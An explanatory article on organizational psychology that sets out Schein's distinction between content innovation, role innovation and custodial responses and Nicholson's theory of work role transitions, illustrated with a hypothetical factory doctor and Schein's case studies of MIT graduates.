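# Content innovation, role innovation and how newcomers change their jobs

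## Work roles and what newcomers learn about them

Content innovation and role innovation are terms from organizational psychology for two ways a newcomer can change a job. In content innovation, the newcomer accepts the job's purpose but changes the knowledge, methods or procedures that serve it. In role innovation, the newcomer rejects or redefines the purpose. Edgar Schein, a social psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew the distinction around 1970. Nigel Nicholson, a British psychologist, later proposed a theory of when a new job changes the person who takes it and when the person changes the job. Both ideas matter to people who have doubts about the direction of an organization they join, including some researchers AI companies employ to reduce the risks of their systems.

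A work role consists of the tasks, methods, relationships and purpose that other people expect of whoever holds a job. A dental receptionist's role includes answering the telephone, keeping the appointment book and stopping the dentists from running late, because dentists and patients would expect the same of her successor. Whether she is brisk or chatty is not part of the role. A written job description covers some of these expectations, usually the ones the employer found easy to write down.

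### Who sets the expectations

Several groups set work roles, and they may disagree about them. Schein's *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management* (1968) draws on interviews with MIT management graduates whom he followed into their first jobs. It is a lecture, which MIT Sloan Management Review carries with a commentary he added in 1988. The graduates learned their roles from official company literature, the example of key people, instructions from a boss or trainer, longer-serving peers, and the rewards and punishments that followed their own experiments. Schein thought the guidance of senior members was one of the most powerful of these influences. He also held that newcomers learn the values of their immediate work group much faster than the company's when the two differ, and that colleagues influence hourly workers far more than the boss does.

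Later researchers considered the possibility that these sources influence newcomers in conflicting ways. Kammeyer-Mueller and Wanberg (2003) treated formal training and orientation materials, leaders, and coworkers as separate influences on a newcomer and looked for differences between them, which earlier research had not done. Hart (2000), in *Three Competing Models of Communication During Organizational Socialization*, used the term "role-sending" for people's efforts to convey a role to someone entering their organization. He criticized scholars for concentrating on the formal structure of induction and overlooking what people tell newcomers, the informal and at times unsanctioned ways they do so, and their relationships with the newcomer. For example, a colleague who quietly mentions that nobody fills in a certain form is helping to define the role, regardless of what the manager wrote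 in the handbook.

Clients and professions add expectations from outside the hierarchy. A dentist's patients and fellow dentists both expect treatment to serve the patient's interest, and the owner of the practice cannot waive the profession's code. Schein observed that managers have no such clear client, because what is best for the stockholder may conflict with what is best for the enterprise, which may conflict with what is best for the customer. Managers also do not typically answer to a body of fellow professionals, as doctors and lawyers do. Some of Schein's own students came close to having such a group. Alumni of the Sloan Fellows programme, a demanding year at MIT for working managers, told him that they had arrived identifying mainly with their companies and left identifying mainly with one another. People with such a group have outside support when a boss's expectations conflict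 with their training.

### The stated job and the job in practice

Because different people convey the role, a job's stated purpose can differ from its purpose in practice. *Socialization practices and their consequences* (Epstein, 1983) lists "what people with a given job title actually do" among the things newcomers must find out. Schein's graduates had found this out, some of them painfully. One company hired a man to introduce linear programming, a mathematical technique for making the best use of limited resources, into a production department. After he arrived, people told him to stop because his success would make the older supervisors and engineers look bad. Another employer recruited a man for his skill in financial analysis, then refused him any data worth analysing for fear he would not keep them confidential. A third graduate joined a group meant to design cost-reduction systems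 for a large manufacturer. His colleagues taught him to pad his expense account, and he left in disgust to start his own businesses.

Schein's explanation was that recruiters and senior people describe one job while the first boss and peers teach another. The recruiters say they are counting on the graduate for fresh points of view and new techniques, but the boss has a department to run and habits to protect. This can happen without anyone lying, since the recruiter may sincerely want the innovation and never meet the supervisors it would embarrass. The changes that supervisors blocked were also modest. Linear programming, which the company had hired the man to bring, would have changed the production department's methods but not its purpose.

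These cases show that such gaps occur, but not how common they are, because Schein chose the cases to illustrate a lecture, and they give only the graduates' side, all from one business school in the 1960s. In his panels, 73 per cent of the class of 1962 had already left their first employer, as had 67 per cent of the class of 1963 and 50 per cent of the class of 1964. Schein interpreted these departures as a refusal to be moulded by organizations whose values clashed with those of the school. The percentages alone do not support so specific an explanation, because able graduates also leave for money or promotion, and the earlier classes had had more time to leave.

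### Organizational socialization

Organizational socialization is the process by which a newcomer learns the expected behaviour and values. Schein described it as "learning the ropes" and limited it to the values, norms and behaviour that the organization or group considers necessary for any new member. He called this learning the price of membership. Van Maanen and Schein's *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, a 1977 working paper published in 1979, instead defines it as the process by which a person "acquires the social knowledge and skills necessary to assume an organizational role" (quoted in *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?*, *Organization Management Journal*). This later definition leaves more room for a newcomer who understands what others expect but disagrees with it, because a person can acquire knowledge without coming to share a value.

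People go through socialization each time they enter a first job, change department or rank, join another organization, or go back to school. Each move is unsettling. Epstein describes newcomers as searching for meaning in clues that may conflict or be hidden, and argues that crossing any organizational boundary can cause anxiety, which people reduce by making sense of the new situation. Because their old habits no longer fit and new ones have not formed, they are unusually open to change.

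Some employers deliberately speed up this learning. Schein describes an engineering supervisor who gave every new engineer a complex circuit to diagnose. The circuit broke several textbook principles but worked very well. When the engineer said it could not possibly work, the supervisor demonstrated it, mentioned that the firm had been selling it for years without complaint, and asked him to explain why it worked. None of the new engineers could, and they came back anxious to learn. Schein called such episodes upending experiences because they overturn newcomers' assumptions about themselves, the company or the job.

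Other changes come slowly. Members of Schein's panels kept their ethical standards through the first year of work, even among less scrupulous colleagues. After promotion, to their great shock, they quickly adopted practices they had condemned in their bosses. In surveys at MIT, students' attitudes on matters such as government intervention in business moved towards those of the faculty during their studies. In a group of Sloan Fellows, this shift had largely reversed within a year of graduation. Schein gives no figures for the reversal, but age or temperament can hardly explain attitudes that shift when people enter a school and shift back when they leave.

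The job is also open to change at the same moment, because its previous holder, if there was one, has left. Van Maanen and Schein wrote that an organization's stability and productivity depend largely on how newcomers come to carry out their tasks. Often newcomers have no predecessor to copy. West, Nicholson and Rees (1987), in *Transitions into newly created jobs*, surveyed 2,304 British managers and followed 1,100 of them over time. Between 34 and 50 per cent of the managers' job moves were into posts that no one had held before. These figures cover only managers, whose posts are probably easier to invent than those of bus drivers or nurses. Even a new post is partly defined in advance, since whoever created it had some purpose in mind.

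Personality may also matter. In Kammeyer-Mueller and Wanberg's model, newcomers who are disposed to be proactive learn more about their surroundings and are more willing to change the role to suit their preferences. On this view, the same person may do a good deal of both learning the role and changing it.

In her doctoral thesis at Aalborg University (2014), Line Revsbæk argues that research on socialization has mostly treated newcomers as people who must learn and fit in, and has neglected what their colleagues learn from them. To help correct this, she studied six people's entry into one organization, but her study was complicated by the fact that the organization was already changing radically when they arrived. If a job looks different a year after someone takes it, the newcomer may have changed it, or the change may already have been under way. Researchers have to separate these two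 explanations before they can credit newcomers with innovation.

Where others expect invention, a newcomer who invents new methods is fulfilling the role, and the new methods are not a sign of disagreement with the organization. When Schein came to MIT in 1956, he had never taught. The dean told him to teach however he liked, as long as he did not copy Harvard's case discussions. Douglas McGregor, the colleague who had invited him, politely refused to lend him the outlines of earlier courses. Schein suffered through the term and devised his own course, as his seniors expected. Epstein found something similar in the main engineering group of a computer firm, where the 13 supervisors she interviewed looked for individualistic and creative recruits, though she heard only the supervisors' side.

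### Methods, mission and strategy

It's easier to describe what a newcomer has changed if we separate the methods of the job, its mission and the organization's strategy. In the dental practice, the receptionist's methods are her ways of working, such as using a paper diary or booking software, making reminder calls the day before, and asking a set of questions when people ring in pain. Her role mission is the purpose of her job, such as keeping the dentists' chairs full. The practice's strategy is the partners' decision about which treatments to sell, to whom and at what price. In this example, they have decided to move out of routine care and into cosmetic work.

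If the receptionist replaces the diary with software and fewer appointments go to waste, she has changed a method but not the mission. If she comes to see the job as getting the people in most need to a dentist soonest, and holds a slot open every morning for emergencies, she has changed the mission, even if she keeps using the same diary. Neither change alters the partners' strategy of moving into cosmetic work. The strategy does limit what she can make of her job, since the partners may forbid the open slot if it costs them money. But she can't change what the practice sells by reorganizing the front desk. The levels overlap only near the top, where someone's job is to set the strategy.

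Schein's list of what newcomers have to learn nearly matches this division. The organization's basic goals and its preferred means of reaching them belong with strategy. The basic responsibilities of the member's role come closest to a role mission, and the behaviour required for effective performance corresponds to methods. The remaining item, rules that maintain the organization's identity and integrity, spans all three. Schein's examples are that a Ford employee must not drive a Chevrolet and that a member must not criticize the organization in public. A rule against public criticism has little effect on someone who wants to improve a procedure, but a much greater effect on someone who thinks the strategy is wrong.

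One of Schein's graduates encountered all the levels in a single conversation. While doing product research, he discovered that an additive approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might harm consumers. His boss strongly encouraged him to forget about it, saying that the additive was the FDA's problem and that if the company worried about such things, it might have to raise prices and would find it hard to compete. The boss narrowed the mission of the job to exclude consumer safety beyond the legal minimum and justified this by the company's strategy of competing on price. He did not object to the researcher's methods.

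### How the theories developed

The main ideas developed between 1968 and 1984. Schein's 1968 lecture described socialization and identified pivotal norms, which a member must accept to remain in the organization. That year he also circulated *The individual, the organization, and the career* (published in 1971), which treated a career as a series of passages across boundaries inside an organization. Schein (1970), in *Occupational socialization in the professions*, made role innovation a subject in its own right. Van Maanen and Schein then connected how an organization brings people in with whether those people later leave the job as they found it, change its content, or change its mission. Nicholson (1984), in *A theory of work role transitions*, considered change in the person together with change in the job and set out to predict which of four combinations of the two would follow a move.

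## How to tell a change of method from a change of purpose

Schein wrote about role innovation in the professions in 1970. Van Maanen and Schein extended the idea to any organization. Besides content innovation and role innovation, they described a custodial response, in which the newcomer accepts both the methods and the mission of the job as they are.

In a hypothetical case, a factory hires a doctor, and the works manager expects her to treat workers' cuts, burns and crushed fingers and get them back to work. If her response is custodial, she cleans and stitches wounds as the last doctor did and keeps the same clinic hours. If she is a content innovator, she brings in a better burn dressing and trains a first-aider on every shift. If she is a role innovator, she decides that her job is to remove the hazards that cause the injuries. She asks where people were standing when they got hurt,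 checks the shop floor for unguarded machines, and presses the manager to fit guards.

Second-hand accounts often blur the difference between the last two doctors. Epstein, summarizing the theory in 1983, arranged all responses on one line from innovative to non-innovative. She reasonably glossed Van Maanen and Schein's word "custodial" as "non-innovative", but the other end of her line has only one category, which would include both the doctor with the new dressing and the doctor who goes after the machines. Many later studies use "role innovation" for any change a newcomer makes to a job, so a finding about role innovation may concern only changes of method, such as the new dressing.

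### A procedure for classifying changes

Both kinds of innovation depend on what the job's mission was to begin with, so anyone who wants to tell them apart has to establish the mission first. The definitions lead to a procedure with three steps:

1. Write down the job's mission as the people who assign the job would state it.
2. List what the newcomer changed, one change to a line.
3. Ask of each change whether those people would call it a better way to the same end or a different end.

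A newcomer's change to a job is content innovation if it is a better way to achieve the job's existing purpose, and role innovation if it changes that purpose. If the newcomer changed nothing, the response was custodial.

The people who assign a job are those who decided the post should exist, chose someone to fill it, and can say that the person has failed at it. At the factory, this is the works manager. The first step shouldn't rely on the newcomer's own statement of the mission, because most people can describe what they would like to do as the real purpose of their job.

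The hardest part is deciding how broadly to word the mission. Even a first-aid course is a change of purpose if the doctor's mission is "stitch wounds", but almost nothing is if the mission is "help the company prosper". The most useful wording is the one her manager would use to judge whether she had done well. Suppose that nobody at the factory got hurt for a year and the clinic stood empty. If her manager would be delighted, the mission was always to keep people fit for work, so removing hazards is a better method and she is a content innovator. She is a role innovator only if he would wonder what he was paying her for. The rest of the example assumes that he would.

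The list of changes needs a separate line for each one, because the same person may make several changes of different kinds. It should include whatever the newcomer has stopped doing and any changes she didn't intend. In *Adjusting to the Emergent*, a study of newcomers at a Danish manufacturer, Revsbæk (2014) counts the unintended effects of newcomers' efforts to learn the job as innovations. For example, the factory doctor might ask every patient how the accident happened just to get to know the place, and find that foremen had begun to tidy up dangerous corners before she could ask about them. The list should leave out opinions, because a doctor who thinks her job ought to be prevention but goes on stitching wounds as before has not yet changed anything.

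Applied to the factory, the procedure gives these results:

| What the doctor does | What the works manager would say | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Stitches and dresses wounds as her predecessor did | Nothing has changed | Custodial response |
| Uses a better burn dressing | A better way to the same end | Content innovation |
| Rebuilds the whole clinic so that the worst injuries come first | A better way to the same end | Content innovation |
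| Spends Friday afternoons looking for unguarded machines | A different end | Role innovation |

The size of a change doesn't determine whether it is a change of method or of purpose. Rebuilding the clinic costs far more and upsets more people than spending a few Friday afternoons on the shop floor, but it is a change of method because it serves the purpose the manager had in mind. Whether anyone expected the change doesn't matter either. The course that Schein had to devise for himself at MIT was content innovation, because its purpose was still to teach social psychology to master's students.

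### Vague and disputed missions

Some jobs have no mission clear enough to write down. *Implementation of district-based clinical specialist teams in South Africa* examines a new role for specialists who were to help improve care in three health districts. The specialists largely agreed on what their colleagues in paediatrics and obstetrics were there to do. They had more trouble understanding the roles of the primary care nurses and family physicians, or connecting those roles to the broader goals of the health system. These two groups were also expected to deal with every problem in primary care. The first step of the procedure therefore produces a usable sentence for the paediatrician, but for the family physician it produces either nothing or a mission so broad that no change could count as a change of purpose.

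When nobody has settled a job's mission, a newcomer who decides what the job is for is defining its purpose, since there is no earlier one for her to reject. This is probably common, since many of the British managers whom West, Nicholson and Rees followed were moving into posts that no one had held before. Even so, a loosely defined job can have a clear purpose. *Using Negotiated Joining to Construct and Fill Open-ended Roles* describes elite restaurant groups in which applicants and existing staff work out parts of a role during trials. At a restaurant in Europe, one applicant demonstrated a more reliable way to alter the surface texture of cooked vegetables. Several cooks promptly changed their daily preparation because the technique had made some of their tasks pointless. Nobody had written the technique into a job beforehand, but it is easy to classify as content innovation because everyone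 in the kitchen already agreed on what the vegetables were for.

The staff of these restaurants distinguished incremental innovations from much rarer disruptive ones. Even a disruptive innovation may not be a role innovation, because a new dish can astonish everyone in the kitchen and still serve the same purpose as the dish it replaced.

A disputed mission is easier to handle than a vague one, because each version can be written down. If the works manager says the doctor is there to treat injuries and the personnel director says she is there to look after the workforce's health, it is sensible to go through the list once for each mission. Her Friday afternoons will count as role innovation under the manager's version and content innovation under the director's.

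A change can also reveal a disagreement about purpose that nobody had noticed. Suppose the doctor stops sending workers with sprained wrists home and instead finds them desk work until they heal. The manager sees fewer lost days and calls this a better way to get people back to work. The clinic nurse thinks the doctor has stopped serving her patients and started serving the production schedule. The nurse understands what happened, but she had always taken the clinic's purpose to be the patient's recovery, while the manager had taken it to be the patient's return to work. Until the desk work began, both purposes had required the same treatment.

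Doctors disagree with one another in the same way. In ReThink Health's *Let’s Help Professionals Become Active Agents in Their Health Ecosystems*, a physician recalls explaining to a friend, a well-known Boston neurologist, why some of the money for health care delivery should go toward addressing the social causes of ill health. The physician saw this as a way to improve everyone's health, but the neurologist saw it as a plan to pay doctors less for their hard work. The physician realized that the neurologist did not think their profession was even partly responsible for the nation's overall health. This is one anecdote, told by one of the two friends, but it shows how members of the same profession can disagree about whether a proposal is a better way to do their job or a different job.

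In these cases, each label should be recorded with the person who applied it, such as "content innovation according to the manager" and "role innovation according to the nurse". Averaging the two opinions would hide a useful difference, because the manager's opinion matters more for whether the doctor keeps her job, and the nurse's matters more for whether the doctor gets any help in the clinic.

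### Missions that shift over time

A new method can change a job's purpose so gradually that no single step looks like a change of purpose. The factory doctor starts to record which machine each patient was using, so that she can keep the right dressings near each workshop. This is plainly a better way to treat injuries. After some months the records show that one press injures somebody every fortnight. The works engineer asks for a copy, then for a monthly list, then for her opinion on a guard. Two years later she spends half the week on prevention, though at each stage the manager would have said she was doing her usual job slightly better.

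To reveal a gradual change of purpose, the doctor's current work has to be compared with the mission as the manager stated it when the doctor arrived. Comparing each month with the one before won't reveal the change. This is a good reason to write the mission down early, since memory is a poor substitute. One of the graduates in Schein's 1968 lecture said that his ethical standards had changed "so gradually over the first five years of work that I hardly noticed it". He was talking about his conscience, not the purpose of his job, but there is no obvious reason why people should keep better track of their job's purpose.

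The manager's view of the job's purpose may have changed too. By the end of the two years, he may sincerely believe that he hired the doctor to prevent accidents. Her work is still correctly called role innovation relative to the original mission, but it is now what he expects, so her successor could carry on in the same way and be entirely custodial.

A newcomer may also return to a mission that the organization states but no longer pursues. For example, the colleagues of Schein's graduate in the cost-reduction group told him to ignore the group's own overstaffing and inefficiency. If he had stayed and cut the group's costs, senior management could have called it ordinary cost reduction, while his colleagues would have thought he was being irrational. Schein observed that senior people often don't act on what they value in principle, and that people lower down may not value it at all.

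The factory doctor's job description might say "prevent and treat injuries" even though the last three doctors only treated them. Whether her inspections are role innovation then depends on whether her manager stands by the description. If he does, even after an inspection stops a production line for a morning, prevention was already part of her mission, and changing how the clinic works is content innovation. If he tells her that nobody takes that paragraph seriously and sends her back to her patients, the mission he assigns is narrower than the written one, and she is a role innovator even though the description supports her. His first reaction is weak evidence, though, because he can easily agree with the description before an inspection stops a line.

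Revsbæk found that newcomers pay attention to the changes an organization says it wants. She defines newcomer innovation as an act that brings the newcomer into line with the desired change and also alters what people habitually do. On her view, we don't have to choose between saying that the newcomer adapted to the organization and saying that the organization adapted to the newcomer. Her definition fits the doctor with the forgotten job description very well, but it is less helpful for telling methods from purposes, because a desired change may be of either kind. For example, a doctor could fit in by changing things both at a company that wants quicker treatment and at one that wants fewer accidents.

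### Rebellion, creative individualism and conformity

Before he wrote about role innovation, Schein had sorted newcomers differently in a lecture in MIT Sloan Management Review, which divides an organization's norms by importance. Pivotal norms are those a member must accept to stay. His first example was belief in getting a job done, and he suggested that for most businesses the pivotal norms also include belief in a reasonable profit, in free enterprise and competition, and in a hierarchy of authority. Relevant norms are desirable but not compulsory, and many concern dress, decorum, living in the right neighbourhood or belonging to the right political party. The same norm can vary in importance within one company. According to Schein, the famous white shirt was pivotal in some parts of IBM, merely relevant in others, and in others hardly anyone cared about it.

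Schein then distinguished three responses. In rebellion, the newcomer rejects all the norms. In creative individualism, the newcomer accepts the pivotal norms and rejects all the others. In conformity, the newcomer accepts everything, and may end up as a copy or even a caricature of the people around him. Schein regarded both rebellion and conformity as failures of socialization. Organizations expel rebels, or the rebels turn their energy to defeating the organization's goals. Conformists stifle their own creativity and push the organization towards a sterile bureaucracy. He wanted companies to produce creative individualists, but thought it was hard to remain one because every promotion or transfer brings new pressure to conform or rebel. For example, an engineer who has absorbed the values of the engineering department has difficulty accepting those of the sales department.

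These responses don't correspond to the later three, because Schein's earlier scheme concerns which norms a person accepts and the later one concerns what she does to the job. Conformity therefore can't be equated with the custodial response, creative individualism with content innovation, or rebellion with role innovation. The factory doctor may refuse to join the company's golf club, vote for a party her colleagues oppose, and still stitch wounds exactly as her predecessor did. She is then a creative individualist with a custodial response to the job. A conformist can also be an innovator, because in a group like the one Epstein studied, where supervisors look for creative recruits, a person who accepts every norm will invent things.

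In her own summary, Epstein treats rebellion as non-innovative, reasoning that rebels are too busy fighting the system to create anything. This may be true of someone who fights everything, but it is less convincing for a person who objects only to the purpose of her own job and has a definite idea of what should replace it.

### Whether role innovation is a form of rebellion

The two schemes conflict when a newcomer rejects or redefines the mission of the job, as a role innovator does. In Schein's scheme, a newcomer accepts none of the norms (a rebel), only the pivotal ones (a creative individualist), or all of them. If accepting the mission is a condition of staying, the role innovator has rejected a pivotal norm, so she isn't a creative individualist. She isn't a rebel either, since she may accept every other norm. Schein's scheme has no category for someone who accepts most of the pivotal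 norms but refuses one.

The doctor may still have the same prospects as a rebel. If a norm really is pivotal, by definition nobody can keep rejecting it and stay. Sooner or later she must leave, give up the redefinition, or get the company to stop treating the old mission as a condition of her employment, and only the last lets her keep the job as she has redefined it.

Much therefore depends on whether a job's mission is usually pivotal, and Schein's examples suggest that it need not be. Profit, competition and hierarchy concern the whole business, so a doctor can believe in all three and still think that the company has misunderstood what a doctor is for. Getting a job done is more ambiguous, because a manager may reply that the job he wants done is the one he gave her. The belief in hierarchy is also likely to cause trouble. A manager who accepts her focus on prevention may still object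 if she stops a machine after he has told her to leave it running. She has then broken a pivotal norm by the way she pursued the new mission, and she might have kept her job by persuading him first.

It's better to judge whether a norm is pivotal before anyone rejects it, based on what the company has dismissed people for in the past and what its managers say they would never tolerate. If we call a norm pivotal only after somebody has lost a job over it, then any role innovator who keeps their job must have rejected a norm that was not pivotal, and the claim that role innovators can keep their jobs becomes true by definition.

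One way out of the conflict is loyalty to a profession. Schein thought that in medicine, law and teaching, professional attitudes help to "immunize" a person against some of the pressures of an organization. The factory doctor who looks for unguarded machines can say that medicine has always included the prevention of disease, and that she is following norms older than the company's. On this account she is a role innovator in the factory but an orthodox member of her profession. This may be part of why the professions were a natural place to study role innovation. *Social awareness and role innovation in engineers* (Plovnick, 1972) soon extended the idea to engineers, who mostly work for companies and seldom have clients of their own.

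Loyalty to her profession makes the doctor's position more respectable, but it doesn't make it safe. Schein warned that organizations may reject people whose professional outlook makes them look disloyal. He also held that a professional is an expert only in her own field, not a "wise man" about everything else. The doctor can speak with authority about what solvent vapour does to the lungs, but she has less authority when she tells the engineers how to redesign a press. A profession can also be as divided as a company. If she worked with the Boston neurologist, she might find that the colleague she was counting on agreed with the works manager.

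Another way out is to show loyalty to the organization's stated aims. Schein described how companies get newcomers to accept very general ideals, such as working for the good of the company, and later use those ideals against them. An engineer who arrives late, for example, is told he lacks concern for the company's good. The doctor can use the same technique on her manager. If the company wrote in its annual report that the safety of its people comes first, her manager can't easily call her a rebel for taking that literally, and she may find allies among senior people who meant it.

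The weakness of this argument is that such ideals are general enough to support almost anything, and senior people usually decide what they mean. When Schein's product researcher worried about a harmful additive, his boss answered with another respectable ideal, that the company had to meet the competition. A works manager can likewise say that even the safest factory cannot keep its workers employed if its prices are too high. Stated aims help most when they are specific, as when a job description names prevention, or when someone with authority over the manager is willing to enforce them.

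The doctor can also keep the pivotal norms intact by asking for a different job. If she brings the manager two years of accident records and he agrees that prevention should be her responsibility, she has changed the mission without defying anyone. Schein proposed that business schools teach something similar, training students to influence an organization from positions of little power without giving up their professional values. His 1988 commentary was more accommodating. As MIT Sloan Management Review summarizes it, he favoured accepting the existing culture and making the best of it. A doctor who followed this advice might get her machine guards by presenting them as a way to reduce the clinic's workload. But she would need the manager's consent, and if he refused, her original problem would remain.

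The works manager's consent is not always enough, either. Suppose the factory makes lead batteries and the lead is making workers ill. With the manager's full support, the doctor can redefine her job as prevention and get masks, extraction fans and regular blood tests. To remove the hazard altogether, the company would have to stop making lead batteries. Neither the doctor nor the works manager can make that decision about what to sell by changing the purpose of the doctor's job.

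## How to predict whether the person or the job will change

We can classify the factory doctor's changes only after she has made them. Nicholson (1984) wanted to predict such changes from what we can know beforehand about a job and the person about to take it. He was also interested in how the newcomer herself changes, which Schein's three responses leave out. A doctor who arrives believing that injuries are bad luck may, two years later, attribute them to bad management, whether or not she has changed anything in the clinic.

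The theory applies to more than starting a job at a new firm. Wang (2015), in a doctoral thesis on Taiwanese expatriates working in Britain, explains that Nicholson defined a work role transition as any change in employment status or any large change in the work itself. This includes a promotion, the loss of a job, and a reorganization that leaves someone at the same desk with different work.

### Two outcomes and four modes

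The theory predicts two outcomes. Personal development is change that the new job causes in the person's values, skills, identity or outlook. Role development is any change the person makes to the job's methods or purpose. Neither term implies improvement. Schein's graduates underwent personal development when they won promotion and took up practices they had condemned in their bosses. A caretaker who stops checking the boiler because it bores him has developed his role.

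Psychologists already knew that people could adjust in both ways. Wang writes that René Dawis and Lloyd Lofquist, who also published a theory of work adjustment in 1984, distinguished active adjustment, in which people change their surroundings to suit themselves, from reactive adjustment, in which they change themselves. Nicholson allowed the two outcomes to vary separately, rather than assuming that the more someone changes the job, the less she has to change herself. A newcomer can therefore change the job, herself, both or neither, which gives four modes of adjustment.

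In replication, neither the person nor the job changes much. For example, a bus driver who moves to a rival company drives the same model of bus to a fixed timetable, and within a week he is working much as he did before.

In absorption, the person changes while the job stays the same. A trainee air traffic controller spends months learning procedures she cannot change. By the end she has new skills, speaks in shorter sentences, and thinks of herself as someone who stays calm.

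Determination is the reverse, because the person changes the job but stays the same. For example, an experienced chef takes over a hotel kitchen and within a month is running it like his last one, with his own menus, suppliers and rules about who may touch the knives.

In exploration, both the person and the job change. A schoolteacher who becomes a museum's first education officer has to invent the school visits. While doing so, she learns to teach from objects instead of textbooks and begins to doubt some of her beliefs about examinations.

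These are the corners of a grid, and many people will fall between them. A chef who replaces half the menu and picks up a few of the old staff's habits is an example of determination or exploration, depending on where we draw the line between a little change and a lot.

### What the job allows and what it demands

The first two predictors, discretion and novelty, describe the job. Discretion is how much freedom the job gives its holder to choose goals, methods, timing and contacts. Novelty is how much the job requires skills and knowledge that the person has not used before.

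Role development depends on how much discretion the job allows. If there is little, other people have already made the choices and will notice if the newcomer makes different ones. The air traffic controller can't try out her own way of spacing aircraft to see whether she prefers it. In a job with a lot of discretion, the newcomer has to make the choices herself, so she is likely to change the job even if she has no great wish to. Two teachers who could each run the museum's school visits as they chose would produce different programmes simply because they know different things.

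How much a newcomer changes personally depends on how new the work is to her. She can do familiar work with the skills and habits she already has, but she must acquire new ones for unfamiliar work, and people who spend months learning to do something often come to see themselves and their work differently.

A job's novelty depends on who takes it, so we can't judge it from the job description alone. The hotel kitchen that is familiar to the chef would bewilder the bus driver. Novelty also depends on the surroundings. Wang argues that Taiwanese staff who moved to their companies' British subsidiaries faced high novelty because of the wide cultural gap between Taiwan and their new workplaces. On that view, an accountant who made such a move could keep the same title, software and employer and still have a novel job.

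Taken together, the two features of the job predict a mode:

- Low discretion and low novelty lead to replication, because the newcomer has no room to change the job and no need to change herself.
- Low discretion and high novelty lead to absorption, because she has a lot to learn and no say over what she learns.
- High discretion and low novelty lead to determination, because she already has a way of working and is free to install it.
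- High discretion and high novelty lead to exploration, because she must make choices about work she doesn't yet understand, and learns from how they turn out.

The prediction for exploration probably oversimplifies the timing. A beginner often can't tell which parts of a job are essential and which are somebody's old habit, so high novelty may delay changes to the job as well as prompt changes in the person. We expect the chef to make most of his changes to the job in the first month and the education officer to make most of hers in the second year.

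We also need to measure different kinds of discretion separately if we want to predict whether someone will change the purpose of her job. She may be free to choose her methods, timing and contacts but have no say over her goals. The factory doctor can decide how to run the clinic, whom to telephone and when to open, but the works manager will object if she decides that the clinic exists to prevent accidents. Her overall score for discretion would be fairly high, and we would correctly predict from it that she will change her job. But we couldn't tell from that score that her freedom doesn't extend to the job's purpose.

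### What the person wants

Two people in identical jobs may adjust differently, and Nicholson traced this partly to differences in their desire for control and desire for feedback.

People with a strong desire for control want their surroundings to suit their own needs and abilities, so they tend to alter the job. Those with little desire for control are more content to meet the job's demands as they are. Discretion also favors role development, because it gives people who have the motive to change their job the opportunity to do so.

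The desire for feedback predicts personal development, as novelty does. People with a strong desire for feedback ask how they are doing, watch how others react, and correct themselves. Each correction may be trivial, but over a year the corrections can add up to different skills and a different idea of what good work is. Someone who doesn't want feedback hears less of it and has fewer reasons to change.

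This part of the argument is open to doubt, because feedback can also lead someone to change the job. If patients tell the dental receptionist that they always get the engaged tone, she could apologise more, but installing a second line would be better. The prediction is more convincing for feedback about the person ("you were short with her") than for feedback about the work.

Combining the motives produces the same four modes. Someone who wants neither control nor feedback will tend towards replication, and someone who wants only feedback will tend towards absorption. Someone who wants only control will tend towards determination, because they change things without asking what others think. Someone who wants both keeps changing the job and finding out what the changes did, which leads to exploration.

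| Predicted mode | Job's discretion | Job's novelty | Desire for control | Desire for feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Absorption | Low | High | Low | High |
| Determination | High | Low | High | Low |
| Exploration | High | High | High | High |

Each row of the table contains two separate predictions, one from the job and one from the person, so all four conditions don't have to hold for the mode to occur.

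### Earlier jobs

Earlier occupational socialization, or what newcomers have learned from previous work, also matters, largely through the predictors already described. Past jobs determine which skills a person has used before, and so how novel the next job will be. They can also shape what she wants from work. After fifteen years of following a manual, a person may have stopped looking for chances to make decisions, and may spend the first month looking for instructions even in a job that lets her decide how to work.

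Experience can therefore have different effects. A long career in one trade makes a similar job less novel, which should reduce personal development. If the job also allows discretion, the newcomer can introduce a complete set of methods from that career, which is how the chef came to rebuild the hotel kitchen. But a long career can also leave someone with values that the new employer finds hard to accommodate, as with the engineer in Schein's lecture who struggled with the outlook of the sales department. To make a forecast, we need to know what the person learned in earlier jobs, not only how many years they worked.

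Colleagues' past experience matters too. Wang reports that Jeffrey Shay and Sally Baack, who studied expatriate hotel managers, argued that a manager may struggle to get innovation from local subordinates who already have experience and have learned the company's norms. This is a reasonable amendment to the theory, because a manager can seldom change her own job much without changing other people's, and those people may have years of practice at the old way of working.

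### How the employer brings people in

The last group of predictors concerns induction, which includes formal training and whatever else the employer does, or neglects to do, with new people. The usual vocabulary comes from Van Maanen and Schein. As Thomas (1999) explains in a doctoral thesis on newcomers to the British Army and a professional services firm, they described six choices, each with two poles:

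| Choice | What the employer decides |
|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Whether newcomers learn in a group or alone |
| Formal or informal | Whether they learn apart from established staff or among them |
| Sequential or random | Whether they know the order of the steps ahead |
| Fixed or variable | Whether the steps have a definite timetable |
| Serial or disjunctive | Whether someone who has held the job is there to learn from |
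| Investiture or divestiture | Whether established staff give them support or withhold it |

The employer may not have planned any of this. For example, if an office forgets to introduce a new clerk to her predecessor, her induction is disjunctive.

Van Maanen and Schein expected newcomers to give a custodial response when their induction was sequential, variable, serial and carried out by divestiture. A newcomer might imitate her experienced colleagues under those conditions because she learns each step from someone who already does the job, doesn't know when the induction will end, and receives little encouragement until she resembles the people around her.

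Gareth Jones, who built the first questionnaire to measure these tactics in 1986, disagreed about two of them. As Thomas recounts, Jones thought that variable timetables and divestiture would make newcomers more uncertain, and that uncertainty would encourage them to innovate. He therefore put fixed timetables and investiture on the custodial side. Both sides assume that newcomers are anxious, but they disagree about whether anxiety leads people to copy or improvise. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, found less innovation among business graduates who had gone through more structured inductions. But they grouped the tactics together, so we can't use this result to decide who was right about the two disputed ones.

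A serial induction gives the newcomer a model to copy, so it should hold back role development, while a disjunctive one leaves her to work the job out and should encourage it. Divestiture should produce more personal development than investiture, because it tells her to change rather than that she is welcome as she is. If she has a predecessor to learn from and colleagues who accept her as she is, replication is likely. If she has a predecessor but her colleagues want her to change, we should expect absorption. The lack of a predecessor suggests determination if her colleagues accept her as she is, and exploration if they want her to change.

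Employers can't always choose whether a newcomer gets a handover. Many of the managers in *Transitions into newly created jobs* had no predecessor to give one.

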